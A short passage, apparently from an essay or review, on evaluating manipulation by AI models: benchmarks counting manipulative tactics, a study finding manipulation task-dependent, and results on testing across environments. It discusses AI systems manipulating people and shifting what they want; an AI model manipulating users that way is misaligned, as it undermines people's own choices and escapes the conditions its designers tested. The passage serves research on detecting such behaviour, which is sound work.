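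Current tests cover more than average outcomes. Akbulut and colleagues count manipulative tactics as well as their results, extending tests that Google reported in the model card for Gemini 3 Pro. But *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, which compares models on six tasks, concludes that a benchmark with a single environment can't adequately characterize manipulation. Bellot and colleagues prove that data from several environments can narrow the range of possible behaviour, which is a reason to test widely and to deploy a system only in conditions close to those tested. That restriction is hard to maintain for a system that changes what people want, because its influence can take them outside the conditions that the designers tested.
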